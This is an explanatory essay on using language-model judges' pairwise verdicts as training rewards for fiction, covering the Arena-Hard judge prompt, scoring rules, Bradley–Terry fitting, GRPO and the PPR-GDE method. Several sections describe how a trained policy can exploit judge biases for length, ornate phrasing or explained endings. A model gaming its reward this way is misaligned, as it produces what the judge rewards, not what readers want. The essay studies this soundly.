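# Pairwise judgements by language models as a reward for creative writing

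## The judge, the two texts and the five criteria

In pairwise judging, a language model reads a prompt and two texts that respond to it, then picks the better text. Researchers adopted the method to rank chatbots because collecting human opinions is slow and costly, and some now use it to train models to write fiction and poetry. The model that learns to write is called the policy, and the model that compares its texts, two at a time, is called the judge. The judge's answer on one pair is a verdict, and a training program converts many verdicts into a numerical reward for each text. Training then makes the policy more likely to produce texts like those with high rewards.

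During training, the policy learns only from the reward, not from readers, so the judge's verdicts limit how good its writing can become. Some errors in the verdicts are random, where the judge picks the worse story on one run but might pick the better one on the next. These should mostly cancel out over thousands of pairs. Other errors are systematic. If a judge regularly prefers stories that explain themselves, the policy will learn to write that way. Telling the two kinds of error apart takes experiments, but some errors may come from the question people ask the judge, and one widely copied version of that question comes from a test for chatbots.

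### Why two texts and not one

A program can check the answer to a sum or run code against tests, but a story has no single correct answer to check against. Measuring how closely a story resembles a reference text doesn't work either, because two good stories written to the same prompt may have no character, event or sentence in common. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) rejected both methods for open-ended questions in general. They instead studied strong language models as stand-ins for human readers, a practice they called "LLM-as-a-judge".

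A judge can mark each text separately or compare two texts. Zheng and colleagues described both methods and saw drawbacks in each. Marks may miss small differences between two answers, and they are likely to shift more than comparisons when a different model becomes the judge. The scale in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), where the judge marks creative texts from 1 to 10, helps show why. An adequate and relevant text earns 4 or 5, and one that shows "clear creativity" earns 6 or 7. The scale doesn't define the boundary between these levels, so the judge needs a settled sense of the whole range of possible stories to use it consistently. When comparing two texts, the judge only has to find the difference between them.

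This argument is reasonable, but a comparison carries less information than a mark. It produces a winner even when both stories are bad. The judge may also prefer story A to story B, B to C, and then C to A, which leaves no ranking. Comparing every pair also becomes impractical as the number of stories grows, since eight stories make 28 pairs and sixteen make 120. The Arena-Hard benchmark avoids this last problem by comparing every text with a single fixed opponent, the baseline.

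### The Arena-Hard instruction

In *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) introduced Arena-Hard as a cheap substitute for Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. They started from 200,000 of the site's questions and had language models check each one for seven qualities, including specificity, technical accuracy and creativity. The 500 questions they kept are mostly well-defined technical problems. Their longer paper, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), gives "Flirty Texting Strategies" as an example of a low-scoring topic. So the judge's instruction, which that paper prints in full, had to work mainly on programming and mathematics.

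It runs as follows. The judge sees the prompt and two answers, A and B, and before assessing either it must write its own answer to the prompt. It then compares A and B with its own answer and corrects any mistakes it finds. After that it considers whether the answers are helpful, relevant and concise, and here the instruction contains definitions:

- Helpful means that the answer "correctly responds to the prompt or follows the instructions". There is a rider: where a prompt is ambiguous, asking the user for clarification counts as more helpful than guessing.
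- Relevant means that every part of the answer connects closely with the request or suits it.
- Concise means "clear and not verbose or excessive".

Next the judge considers creativity and novelty, but only "when needed", and without a definition of either. Finally it looks for important information missing from the answers. This is in effect a fifth criterion, completeness, though the word is not used. The judge explains its reasoning and ends with one of five labels: A significantly better, A slightly better, a tie, B slightly better, or B significantly better.

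Much of this comes from the instruction that Zheng and colleagues wrote for MT-Bench, their set of 80 multi-turn questions. Their judge considered six factors: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It could answer A, B or tie, and was told to ignore the order of the two answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The Arena-Hard version drops depth, level of detail and the warnings about order, length and names. It adds conciseness and replaces accuracy with a separate search for errors. For fiction, the most important change is probably that creativity, which used to rank equally with helpfulness, now applies only if the judge decides that the prompt calls for it.

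Having the judge write its own answer was also tested earlier, on mathematics problems. Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 could solve a problem when asked directly and still misjudge other models' solutions to it. In one problem, a man buys books for a total of $280. GPT-4 got this right by itself, but when it judged two answers of $115 and $295, it endorsed the $295 answer and its arithmetic. The researchers then had GPT-4 judge answers to ten mathematics questions, each in both orders, and counted how often it passed a wrong answer as correct. It did so in 14 of 20 cases with the ordinary instruction, 6 when it had to solve the problem first, and 3 when it was given a separately prepared reference answer.

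This remedy doesn't work for stories, because the judge's own story is not a correct solution that the other two can fail to match. It is just a third story, yet the judge must compare the other two with it. In an example from the appendix to Li and colleagues, a user asked for a melody in the style of a folk tune, in ABC notation (which writes music with letters), and the judge had to choose between a tune by GPT-4 and one by GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judge first composed its own tune, which it described as having the AAB form typical of folk music. It then faulted GPT-3.5-Turbo's tune for lacking an AAB or AB form and for including a rest. It wrote that creativity and novelty were "not particularly applicable" because the task was to write in a traditional style. It judged GPT-4's tune slightly better.

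A single verdict is weak evidence. The judge may well have favored AAB as the right form for a folk tune before it wrote anything, and the user did ask for a familiar style. Still, many creative writing requests call for a familiar style (a sonnet, a detective story, a fairy tale), and a judge that reasons this way could disregard creativity in a large share of them.

The wording still appears in later papers. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) gives it as a judge prompt for Chatbot Arena data, with an added sentence about images. *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on training judges with human critiques, also reprints it. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used it as the default instruction for the 500 hard prompts in Arena-Hard 2.0.

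Version 2.0 also added a second set of prompts, 250 for creative writing, which *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes alongside the hard ones. Yorke's reprint establishes the wording of the judge's instructions for the hard prompts only, and the wording for the creative set may well differ. Research groups also put different questions to the judge on the creative prompts. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* drops the comparison and has its judge mark each text for creativity, relevance and language quality. *SPARD* (2026), a paper on scheduling the training data for such models, keeps the comparison, with GPT-4o as the judge and another OpenAI model as the baseline, whereas in the results table of *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* the model fixed at exactly 50% is Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Two papers that report a score for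 "Arena-Hard creative writing" may therefore have measured different things.

### From five labels to a score

A judge may favour whichever text it reads first, so Arena-Hard has it judge every pair twice, once in each order. For 500 prompts, that makes 1,000 verdicts per model. Under the rule Yorke sets out, a strong preference counts as three wins for the preferred answer, a slight preference as one, and a tie as half a win. A statistical formula called the Bradley–Terry model combines the results for all models, and the published figure is a model's estimated chance of beating the baseline.

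Li and colleagues used five labels so that a heavy defeat would count for more than a narrow one, which they found helped to separate models. The distinction is clear on technical questions, where a wrong answer is much worse than a clumsy one. Even there, judges used the labels differently. When Li and colleagues compared verdicts by hand, they found that GPT-4-Turbo marked errors down severely, while Claude 3 Opus tended not to call anything "significantly better". It is harder to say what "significantly" would mean when comparing two stories, yet the label triples the weight of the verdict.

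The rule for combining the two orders matters as well. Suppose that a judge calls story B significantly better in one order, and in the other order calls story A slightly better. Under the Arena-Hard weights B has three wins and A has one, so B takes 75% of the points from a pair on which the judge contradicted itself. Zheng and colleagues used a stricter rule for MT-Bench, under which an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and they would have recorded a tie. Yorke scores the five labels from −2 to +2 and averages the two orders. Here that gives

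(2 − 1) / 2 = +0.5,

which counts as a win for B.

So the same two verdicts can count as a tie, a win or three quarters of a win. The choice may not matter much for ranking whole models. Yorke reached the same conclusions with equally spaced labels as with Arena-Hard's weights, although only for one pair of models on coding and mathematics. The choice matters more when the outcome of each pair is itself used as a training signal.

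### Two short stories under the five criteria

The criteria are easier to assess on a case. Take an invented one, in which the prompt asks for a very short story about someone returning a borrowed ladder. Here is story A:

> Ruth brought the ladder back on Sunday. Mr Hale's blinds were down and there were eight newspapers on the step. She leaned the ladder against the wall under his bedroom window and stood there for a while, one hand on the lowest rung.

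And story B:

> Ruth brought the ladder back on Sunday. Mr Hale's blinds were down and there were eight newspapers on the step, so she knew that something was wrong. She climbed up to his bedroom window and saw him on the floor. The ambulance came, but he had been dead for a week. Ruth wished she had called on him sooner, and from then on she looked in on all her neighbours.

Many readers would prefer A, which stops before the discovery and leaves it to them. Some would feel cheated and prefer B. The example is meant to show which text each criterion favours, so it does not need a right answer.

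Helpfulness hardly favours either text, since both are very short stories about returning a ladder and so follow the instructions. The criterion's clause about ambiguity is odder. Almost everything about this prompt is open (who the person is, whether the story should be funny, how short "very short" is), so read literally, the clause would make a reply that asked the user three questions more helpful than either story. A sensible judge will ignore it. The clause is good advice for a vague question about a database, but a writing prompt leaves such choices open so that the writer can make them.

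A and B are nearly even on relevance too. B arguably drifts, since its last sentence is about neighbours rather than the ladder. A could also be marked down because it states no connection between the newspapers and the ladder. But any reader who has worked out what the newspapers mean will find them the most relevant thing in the story, so a judge's view of A's relevance depends on whether it has made that inference.

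A's length favours it on conciseness, at 43 words against B's 70, but the definition requires clarity as well as the absence of excess. B's remark that Ruth "knew that something was wrong" is excess, because the blinds and the newspapers already show this. A has no excess, but if clarity means that the reader can tell what has happened, A lacks it.

A probably wins on creativity if the judge considers it. The prompt doesn't call for originality, and the judge could decide, as with the folk tune, that none is needed. The judge also has no definition of creativity, so it might credit B for having more plot.

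The next criterion is missing information, and B wins it easily. A does not tell the reader what happened to Mr Hale, whether Ruth climbed the ladder, or what she felt. A judge that follows the instruction carefully will list these as gaps. If the judge has just written its own story ending with a discovery, it will treat the gaps as larger.

The idea of "missing information" fits explanations better than stories. Suppose the user had asked how to set up a ladder safely, and one answer left out the need for level ground. Anyone could identify the missing fact, and adding it would help every reader without changing the rest of the answer. Story A also leaves out a fact that anyone could identify, that Mr Hale is dead, but adding it would produce something close to story B. The unease of the last line, with Ruth's hand on the rung, depends on nobody having said that he is dead.

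Completeness and conciseness also conflict in an explanation, since every added fact adds words, but there the user's purpose determines how much to include. An answer should contain only what the reader needs for the task. A story serves no such task, so only the judge's own taste can determine how much is enough. The instruction also gives no weights for the criteria. A judge could call A slightly better for its economy or B slightly better for its completeness and follow the instruction exactly in either case.

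The instruction's wording can affect training through pairs like this one. If the judge's verdict changes from run to run, these pairs mostly add noise to the reward. If the judge regularly favours completeness, the policy gets more reward for stories that tell the reader what happened and what to feel about it, and over a long training run it will write more of them. The instruction alone is not enough to tell which happens. In practice, judges barely separate the criteria they are given, so a general impression may decide more verdicts than any one of the five.

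### Criteria written for fiction

Researchers who focus on stories and long-form writing have written other lists of criteria. *LitBench* (2025) is a benchmark for judges of creative writing, and one of its prompts has the heading "Writer-ly Criteria". *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains a model on prompts from a Reddit forum where people post story ideas for others to write up, and uses Google's Gemini as the training judge. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026), a paper on rewards for writing tasks, reprints the judge prompt of the Arena-Write benchmark, which keeps Arena-Hard's five labels but not its criteria.

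| Instruction | Form of the verdict | Qualities the judge weighs |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, in Li and colleagues | five labels | helpfulness, relevance, conciseness, creativity "when needed", missing information |
| *LitBench*, writer-ly criteria | A or B | imagery, tension, pattern, energy, insight |
| *Right in the Right Way* | A or B | fit to the prompt, coherence, imagery, tension, narrative substance |
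| Arena-Write, in *From Coarse to Fine* | five labels | among others: writing quality, originality, specificity and detail, tone and style |
| *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* | marks from 1 to 10 | creativity, relevance, language quality |

The list in *Right in the Right Way* matters most here because its judge supplied a reward for training on stories. It differs most from Arena-Hard's list on length. Arena-Hard gives credit for conciseness, but this judge must not prefer a story merely because it is shorter or more concise, since some prompts call for substantial fiction. That rule seems sensible for long stories, though it removes one of story A's few clear advantages.

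Tension, which is in both this list and LitBench's, tends to favour story A, which ends at its most tense moment, while B resolves the tension halfway through and continues for two more sentences. Imagery also tends to favour A, which ends on a hand and a rung, while B ends on a resolution to be a better neighbour. Insight and narrative substance could favour either story, since B states a lesson and has more events, while A leaves any lesson to the reader. A judge using either list could still choose B, but neither list has a criterion like missing information, so A's unstated ending no longer counts as a fault in itself.

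Arena-Write's list stays closer to the chatbot criteria it came from. It adds a consistent style and prose "with elegance", but under specificity the judge must check for concrete examples or detailed explanations, and creativity again counts only if applicable. B's explanations could therefore earn credit again under this list.

*LitBench* chose the criteria in its fiction lists by how well they predicted preferences, rather than deriving them from literary theory. It tested six manually written prompts, each with different criteria, on 500 pairs using a mid-sized model from each family, and kept the prompt that gave each family the highest accuracy. This approach is practical and probably a good one, but a list that suits one family of models may not suit another.

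Other lists of criteria include the reader's feelings, which the five Arena-Hard criteria leave out. *SPARD* describes the EQ-Bench creative writing test as using 32 open-ended prompts and a judge that assesses narrative flow and emotional depth, with scoring meant to limit any advantage for longer texts. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) has a judge prompt for EQ-Bench with four criteria, each on a scale from novice to exceptional. The top grade for the first criterion, originality and imagination, goes to a story whose plot has "highly original, unpredictable twists". Arena-Hard does not define creativity, but a definition can also lead to poor judgements. By this one, neither Ruth story would do well, and A would do worse than it deserves, since its effect comes from holding back an event that the reader can already predict.

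A better list of criteria does not guarantee better verdicts either. Surge AI, a company with a rival benchmark that relies on human writers, looked at a story by the model then ranked second on EQ-Bench and found it "intensely overwritten", with a metaphor in nearly every sentence. It argues that automated graders reward the surface features of creative writing, while human readers feel their cumulative effect. The company has a product to promote, and one story proves little about a ranking. But the style it describes also appears in a science fiction chapter by DeepSeek-R1, one of EQ-Bench's *Sample Outputs*, where threats are "velvet-clad fists" and a hologram looks "less like a key and more like a fuse". A judge that considered each phrase separately could accept it as imagery, and a policy that earned slightly more reward for each one would have an incentive to write many of them.

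## From verdicts to a training reward

Research groups turn verdicts such as "A slightly better" into a training signal in four main ways. Some train a separate model to produce scores that agree with a set of collected verdicts. Some have the judge compare each new text with a fixed reference text, and others have it compare the policy's own texts with one another. Others train the policy directly on the preferred and rejected texts, without a numerical reward. These methods differ a great deal in how often the judge has to run, and somewhat in which of its errors affect the policy.

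### Fitting scores to verdicts

A scalar reward model reads one text and returns one number. Nobody tells it what the numbers should be. It learns them from pairs in which the judge (or a human reader) preferred one text, using a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(rA − rB) = 1 / (1 + e^(rB − rA))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two texts, and the sigmoid function turns the gap between them into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Because only the gap matters, adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probabilities. So unlike a rating of 4 out of 5, a score of 4 doesn't by itself mean that a text is good.

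For each pair the training program computes a loss,

loss = −ln sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected),

and adjusts the model to make the average loss smaller. If the preferred text is ahead by 1, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. It is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 1.31 if the preferred text is behind by 1. The model gains by pushing the two scores apart, but a contrary verdict on a similar pair then costs it more. When the judge prefers one kind of text 73% of the time, the average loss is smallest at a gap of exactly 1.

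The formula also accepts the judge's probabilities in place of wins and losses, so a 51% preference counts for much less than a 99% one. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used it this way to rank chatbots and got more accurate estimates than with plain wins.

The judge compares all the pairs before training starts. Judging 50,000 pairs in both orders takes 100,000 calls, and the reward model can then score any number of new texts without the judge. But as the policy improves, it writes texts unlike any in those pairs, and the reward model has to extrapolate from the judge's earlier verdicts.

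### Comparing texts during training

The other way to get a number is to run the judge on the policy's latest texts. This is simple with a fixed reference, meaning one good answer to each prompt, collected in advance. The judge compares every new text with the reference, and the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two models of about 8 billion parameters this way on 7,500 chat prompts, with references written by GPT-4o. They also trained the same models on direct marks from 1 to 10. Averaged over five benchmarks, the models trained on comparisons scored higher, 39.9 to 35.8 for one model and 67.0 to 63.0 for the other. On the creative writing benchmark they scored slightly lower, 62.95 to 64.10 and 68.08 to 69.56. Those gaps are small, and the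 comparisons were only a baseline for the team's own method, which uses written critiques, but the result is a reason not to assume that a gain on chat carries over to fiction.

A fixed reference also stops being useful once all of the policy's texts beat it, because they all get a reward of 1 and the program can no longer tell the best from the worst. Writing-Zero, a training method for writing, avoids this by taking the reference from the policy's own texts. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried something similar. Their reference was the text that the policy produces when it always picks the most likely next word. This keeps the reference at about the right level, but two texts that both beat it are never compared with each other, so their order remains unclear.

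Comparing every text with every other solves that problem. A text's reward is then its win rate, the share of its opponents that it beats. To reduce the number of comparisons, researchers have borrowed tournament formats from sport. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had the most success with a seeded knockout. The judge first compares each text with the reference to get a rough ranking, and the strongest seeds then start against the weakest. On travel planning, with groups of eight, policies trained with the knockout won 32.5% of comparisons with a set of baseline answers, up from 16.4% before this training. The figure was 32.9% when the judge compared all pairs and 27.8% when it used only the comparisons with the reference.

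If a format skips some pairs, a text that faces only weak opponents will have a win rate that overstates its quality. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) addresses this by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons within a group, so that a win over a strong text raises the score more than a win over a weak one. The number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the group's size.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward at all. It keeps the Bradley–Terry loss, but where the formula has a text's score it puts

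β × ln(probability of the text under the policy / its probability under the original model),

with β a constant that the researchers choose. Lowering the loss therefore makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one, and the policy serves as its own reward model. One verdict per pair is enough. In its usual form the method works through a stock of old pairs, so it shares the reward model's problem with ageing.

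The table gives the number of judge calls per prompt for a group of G texts. The last column doubles the count to cover judging each pair in both orders.

| Route | Calls, one order | Group of 8, both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | none in training; one per stored pair beforehand | 0 |
| Fixed reference | G | 16 |
| Reference from within the group | G − 1 | 14 |
| All pairs | G(G − 1)/2 | 56 |
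| Seeded knockout | 2G − 2 | 28 |
| Disjoint pairs (each text meets one other) | G/2 | 8 |
| DPO, one pair per prompt | 1 | 2 |

The number of calls to the judge is only a rough guide to training time. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, trained a model to write research reports and measured how long each kind of reward took. Marking eight reports separately took 8 calls per prompt and about 11 hours of training. Comparing all pairs took 28 calls and 89 hours. A single knockout took 7 calls but 60 hours, probably because the judge has to read two long reports in each call and each round has to wait for the one before.

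### The group average

Most of these experiments use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to turn rewards into changes in the policy. The policy writes several texts for one prompt, and each text's reward R becomes an advantage:

advantage = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of the words in texts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. A cap limits how much one update can change the policy, and a penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from the original model. GRPO uses the group average to estimate how much reward to expect, while PPO, an older method, trains a second network to do this.

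Subtracting the average suits comparisons well. If a judge is harsh on every story about ladders, the harshness cancels, and only the differences between the eight ladder stories remain. Dividing by the standard deviation is more troublesome. Suppose four stories get marks of 0.84, 0.85, 0.86 and 0.85, which give advantages of −1.41, 0, 1.41 and 0. Marks of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 give the same advantages, so a difference of a hundredth moves the policy as much as a difference of three tenths.

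Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that this is what holds back training on marks. As a policy improves, its texts become more alike and their marks crowd together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. In an example they examined, marks varied about as much when the same text was marked repeatedly as they did between different texts. The division then enlarges differences that are mostly noise.

Their remedy is to replace marks with ranks, spaced evenly from 1 for the best text to 0 for the worst. This guarantees a spread, but it is the same whether the eight stories range from superb to unreadable or are nearly identical. If the judge can't tell the stories apart, the ranks are also noise, and they affect training as much as ranks that reflect real differences. Leaving out the division, as Huang and colleagues did, helps when marks are crowded together but not with ranks, whose spread is fixed.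 A better protection is to leave out the pairs that the judge can't decide.

### PPR-GDE, step by step

*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called PPR-GDE that turns pairwise verdicts into a reward. For each prompt, the policy writes eight texts, which the program splits at random into four pairs. The judge sees each pair twice, once in each order, and must name a winner each time. If it names the same text both times, that text wins. If it changes its answer, the program drops both texts from the update rather than giving them a reward of zero, which would still count in the group average. If the judge contradicts itself on all four pairs, the prompt adds nothing to the update.

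A losing text gets −1. A winning text gets the length of the shortest winner in the group divided by its own length, so the shortest winner gets 1 and a winner twice as long gets 0.5. (The paper multiplies both rewards by a constant, taken as 1 here.)

Take a group of four texts in which both pairs have a clear winner, one of 200 words and one of 400. The rewards, with each winner followed by its loser, are

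1, −1, 0.5, −1.

Their average is −0.125 and their standard deviation is 0.893, which gives advantages of about

1.26, −0.98, 0.70, −0.98.

Both winners become more likely, the shorter one more so. Both would still become more likely if the second winner had 2,000 words, although its reward would fall to 0.1 and its advantage to 0.39. The losers' lengths make no difference.

The full method adds a bonus for variety. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program measures how far each text lies from the centre of a small subgroup. The most distant text gets a bonus of 1 and the nearest gets 0, and the bonus is then multiplied by a weight. If the texts in the subgroup are all very close together, none gets a bonus.

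Pairing eight texts at random takes 8 calls, against 56 for all pairs in both orders, but the reward then depends partly on which opponent a text gets. Even with a perfect judge, the second-best text has a one in seven chance of meeting the best and losing, and the second-worst has the same chance of meeting the worst and winning. These random errors should even out over thousands of prompts because, leaving aside the length discount, a text's expected reward still depends only on how many of the other seven it would beat.

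The study tested the method on role-play, in which a model answers questions in the voice of a given character. Cao and colleagues trained three small models, of 0.6, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on 11,895 examples and limited each reply to 512 tokens (a few hundred words). For comparison they trained the same models with PPO and GRPO on marks from 0 to 5. They then had language models grade the replies for speaking style, general quality and knowledge of the character, each out of 5, and counted how many distinct clusters of meaning the replies formed. These are the results for the largest model:

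| Training | Style | General quality | Character knowledge | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 | 3.11 | 4.20 | 3.28 |
| PPO, marks | 4.71 | 2.74 | 4.72 | 1.54 |
| GRPO, marks | 4.88 | 2.51 | 4.79 | 1.98 |
| Comparisons, no variety bonus | 4.97 | 2.81 | 4.90 | 1.84 |
| Marks with variety bonus | 4.22 | 2.72 | 4.32 | 7.67 |
| PPR-GDE in full | 4.99 | 2.60 | 4.93 | 2.27 |

The third and fourth rows give the fairest test of comparisons against marks, since neither has the bonus. Comparisons are ahead by 0.09 on style, 0.30 on general quality and 0.11 on knowledge. The gain is consistent, though style scores were so close to 5 that the scale had little room to show one. Adding the bonus to comparisons increases variety but lowers general quality somewhat. With marks, the bonus dominates, and the replies are very varied but fit the character much less well. Every kind of training lowered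 general quality, and all except marks with the bonus lowered variety. On the smallest model, the full method scored 2.25 on general quality, compared with 2.99 for GRPO.

It is harder to say whether people would prefer the replies. The study had no human readers, and its graders used much the same criteria as its training judge, which was instructed to look for replies that fit the character's personality and way of speaking. The paper's own examples leave some doubt. When asked what gives people warmth and comfort, the GRPO model playing the poet Li Bai replies in a couple of sentences. The PPR-GDE model's reply runs to a dozen lines, in which the poet raises a cup to the moon and says five times that a friend's shadow, arrival, laughter or drunkenness "is spring".

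That reply is also long, despite the length discount and an instruction to the judge to favour conciseness. A discount of this kind does not stop a policy from writing longer texts, which may explain the reply's length. The formula compares winners only with other winners in the same group, so if all the policy's texts double in length, their rewards don't change. A single text can also be longer than the rest without losing reward if the judge favours length strongly enough. Suppose a text has an even chance of winning, and doubling its length would halve its reward for a win. Its expected reward stays at zero if the extra words raise its chance of winning to two in three, and rises if they raise it further. These examples can't show that this happened, and the variety bonus may have contributed.

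### Random errors and errors in one direction

Suppose that the judge makes random errors at a rate e, so that with probability e it picks the worse of two texts, whatever they are like. With rewards of 1 and −1, the better text can expect

(1 − e) × 1 + e × (−1) = 1 − 2e.

The better text's expected reward is 1 if the judge makes no errors, 0.6 at an error rate of 20%, and 0 at 50%, where the verdicts are random. At any error rate below 50%, the better text still has the higher expected reward. The policy therefore gets a weaker training signal in the right direction, and more comparisons can compensate. The average reward is two standard errors above zero after about 7 verdicts at an error rate of 20%, 21 at 30% and 96 at 40%. A fitted reward model behaves similarly. If the judge would prefer a text 73% of the time but a tenth of its verdicts are reversed at random, the score gap shrinks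 from 1 to about 0.78, and the order stays the same.

Judging each pair in both orders and dropping pairs with contradictory verdicts also reduces errors. If the errors in the two orders are independent and each occurs 20% of the time, the judge is right twice on 64% of pairs, contradicts itself on 32%, and is wrong twice on 4%. The error rate among the pairs kept is just under 6%. The gain is probably smaller in practice, since a judge that misreads a story in one order may well misread it in the other.

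Errors that share a direction don't average out over many comparisons. In the two stories about the borrowed ladder, one stops before the discovery of the body and the other explains everything. If readers are evenly divided between the two kinds of ending, but the judge prefers the explained one 60% of the time, explaining the ending has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. After 100 comparisons, the standard error of that average is about 0.1, so the effect could still be luck. After 10,000, it is about 0.01, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. More comparisons therefore train the policy more reliably to explain its endings, even though readers as a whole don't prefer explained endings.

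Judging each pair in both orders exposes a judge that always picks the first text, since it contradicts itself on every pair. A preference for length, ornament or tidy endings goes undetected, because the judge can pick the same story in either position. Random noise doesn't protect the policy from such a preference either, because it shrinks the reward for a tidy ending and the reward for real quality by the same factor.

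GRPO limits the damage because it only compares texts within a group. The policy can learn to explain its endings only while some stories in a group do so and others don't. Once they all do, the preference has no further effect. A preference for length has no such limit, because some texts are always longer than others.

Careful judging, like careless judging, can produce errors that share a direction. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, separate the choice of criteria from how rigorously the judge applies them. On subjective tasks the choice can decide the verdict, so a judge can apply the wrong criterion faultlessly and still be wrong. In one story-writing example, the judge, while listing its criteria, gave "Originality" a probability of 83% as the next one, but the human annotator had cared about factually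 verifiable details. A judge that habitually chose criteria this way would make the same error on every such pair, even while giving good reasons for its verdicts.

The two kinds of error can't be fully separated. A judge may make more random errors on subtle stories than on obvious ones. The rewards for subtlety then shrink more, and the policy learns more slowly from those comparisons, even though the errors don't favour either side.

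### Preferences that run in a circle

All of this assumes that the texts can be ranked. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no scores can represent its preferences, since rC would have to be both lower and higher than rA.

The Bradley–Terry formula shows what is lost. If the judge holds each of the three preferences at 73%, each calls for a gap of 1, and the gaps around the circle should add up to 3. For any set of scores they add up to 0:

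(rA − rB) + (rB − rC) + (rC − rA) = 0.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) states the general rule that no scalar reward can reproduce the preferences unless this sum is zero. The best-fitting reward model gives all three texts the same score, so it predicts 50% for every pair, even though the judge had a definite preference in each.

Comparing texts during training doesn't recover cyclic preferences, where the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the judge compares all three pairs, each text wins once and loses once, so all the advantages are zero. With a fixed reference, the outcome depends on which text is the reference. If it is B, then A wins and C loses, but if it is A, then C wins and B loses. Xu and colleagues found that rankings of chatbots also changed with the choice of baseline.

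A judge can arrive at a circle without being confused. *TAME* (2026), a paper on self-improving systems, has a numerical example that is easy to adapt to stories. Three stories have the following marks, and the judge prefers whichever story is ahead on most of the criteria:

| Story | Concise | Creative | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

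Story A beats story B on conciseness and creativity, B beats C on conciseness and completeness, and C beats A on creativity and completeness. Every verdict is reasonable, and all three stories average 0.6. A program that kept replacing its current story with one the judge preferred could cycle through the three stories forever. It could not do this if each replacement had to raise a single score, because a score that only rises never returns to an earlier value.

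In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking about each criterion separately would reduce circles. They used 100 prompts, each with its own checklist. Circles were less common when the judge compared the texts on one item at a time than when it gave a single verdict on the whole list, but they did not disappear, because the judge was sometimes inconsistent even about one criterion.

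How often circles occur depends on the judge and on the texts. Xu and colleagues found them on 4% to 8% of prompts with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and on 21% to 23% with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, though both models are now old. The figure for GPT-4-Turbo was highest when the three chatbots being compared were about equally good. The researchers found no circles among 20 chatbots when they averaged over all prompts, so the problem is mild for ranking models. Training is less favourable because it compares texts by the same policy, which tend to be close in quality. Even so, a circle among three weak stories in a group of eight does little harm if the other five all beat those three.

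Some researchers drop the single score and treat the judge's preferences as the rules of a game. They look for the policy that does best against whichever opponent is hardest for it to beat. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains the idea as a lottery over texts. If one text beats all the others, it gets the whole probability. If three texts beat one another in a circle by equal margins, as in rock, paper, scissors, each gets a third. This is attractive for fiction, where a policy that writes all three kinds of story is arguably better than one that settles on a single kind.

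Zhang, Yu and colleagues built a training method on this principle that also focuses on the criterion where the policy is currently weakest. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 49.2 on Arena-Hard, up from 42.4 before training. A version trained with one overall verdict instead of separate judgements on each criterion reached 44.2. On AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, the two versions scored almost the same, at 55.4 and 55.3. They did not test the method on fiction.

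### Marks or comparisons

The main argument for using comparisons in training is that GRPO only requires a judgement of which text in a group is better, and a comparison provides this directly. The results partly support this. In writing tests that also covered summaries and question answering, Zhang, Chen and colleagues reached an average of 80.3 with their knockout and 73.6 with GRPO on marks, from a starting point of 72.2. Some of this large difference may arise because their method also let the comparing judge read the policy's reasoning, while the marking judge saw only the answer.

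Yang and colleagues found a less stable advantage. After one pass through the training data, comparing all pairs scored 46.3, against an average of 39.0 for five methods based on marks. After the second pass, it scored 50.6 and the best of those five scored 50.7. The best knockouts stayed ahead at about 55, but scores rose and fell as the number of repeated knockouts changed. After the first pass, three knockouts scored 52.3 and four scored 46.3. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of this variation is probably chance. The same model also judged both training and the final test, which would reward a policy for learning that model's preferences.

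The case for separate marks is strongest where surface style can mislead the judge. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the losing answer in pairs of chatbot answers to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged. The rewriting reversed about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate marks. They also gave judges pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well, so the correct result was a tie. Separate marks tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while direct comparisons tied in only 2% to 7%.

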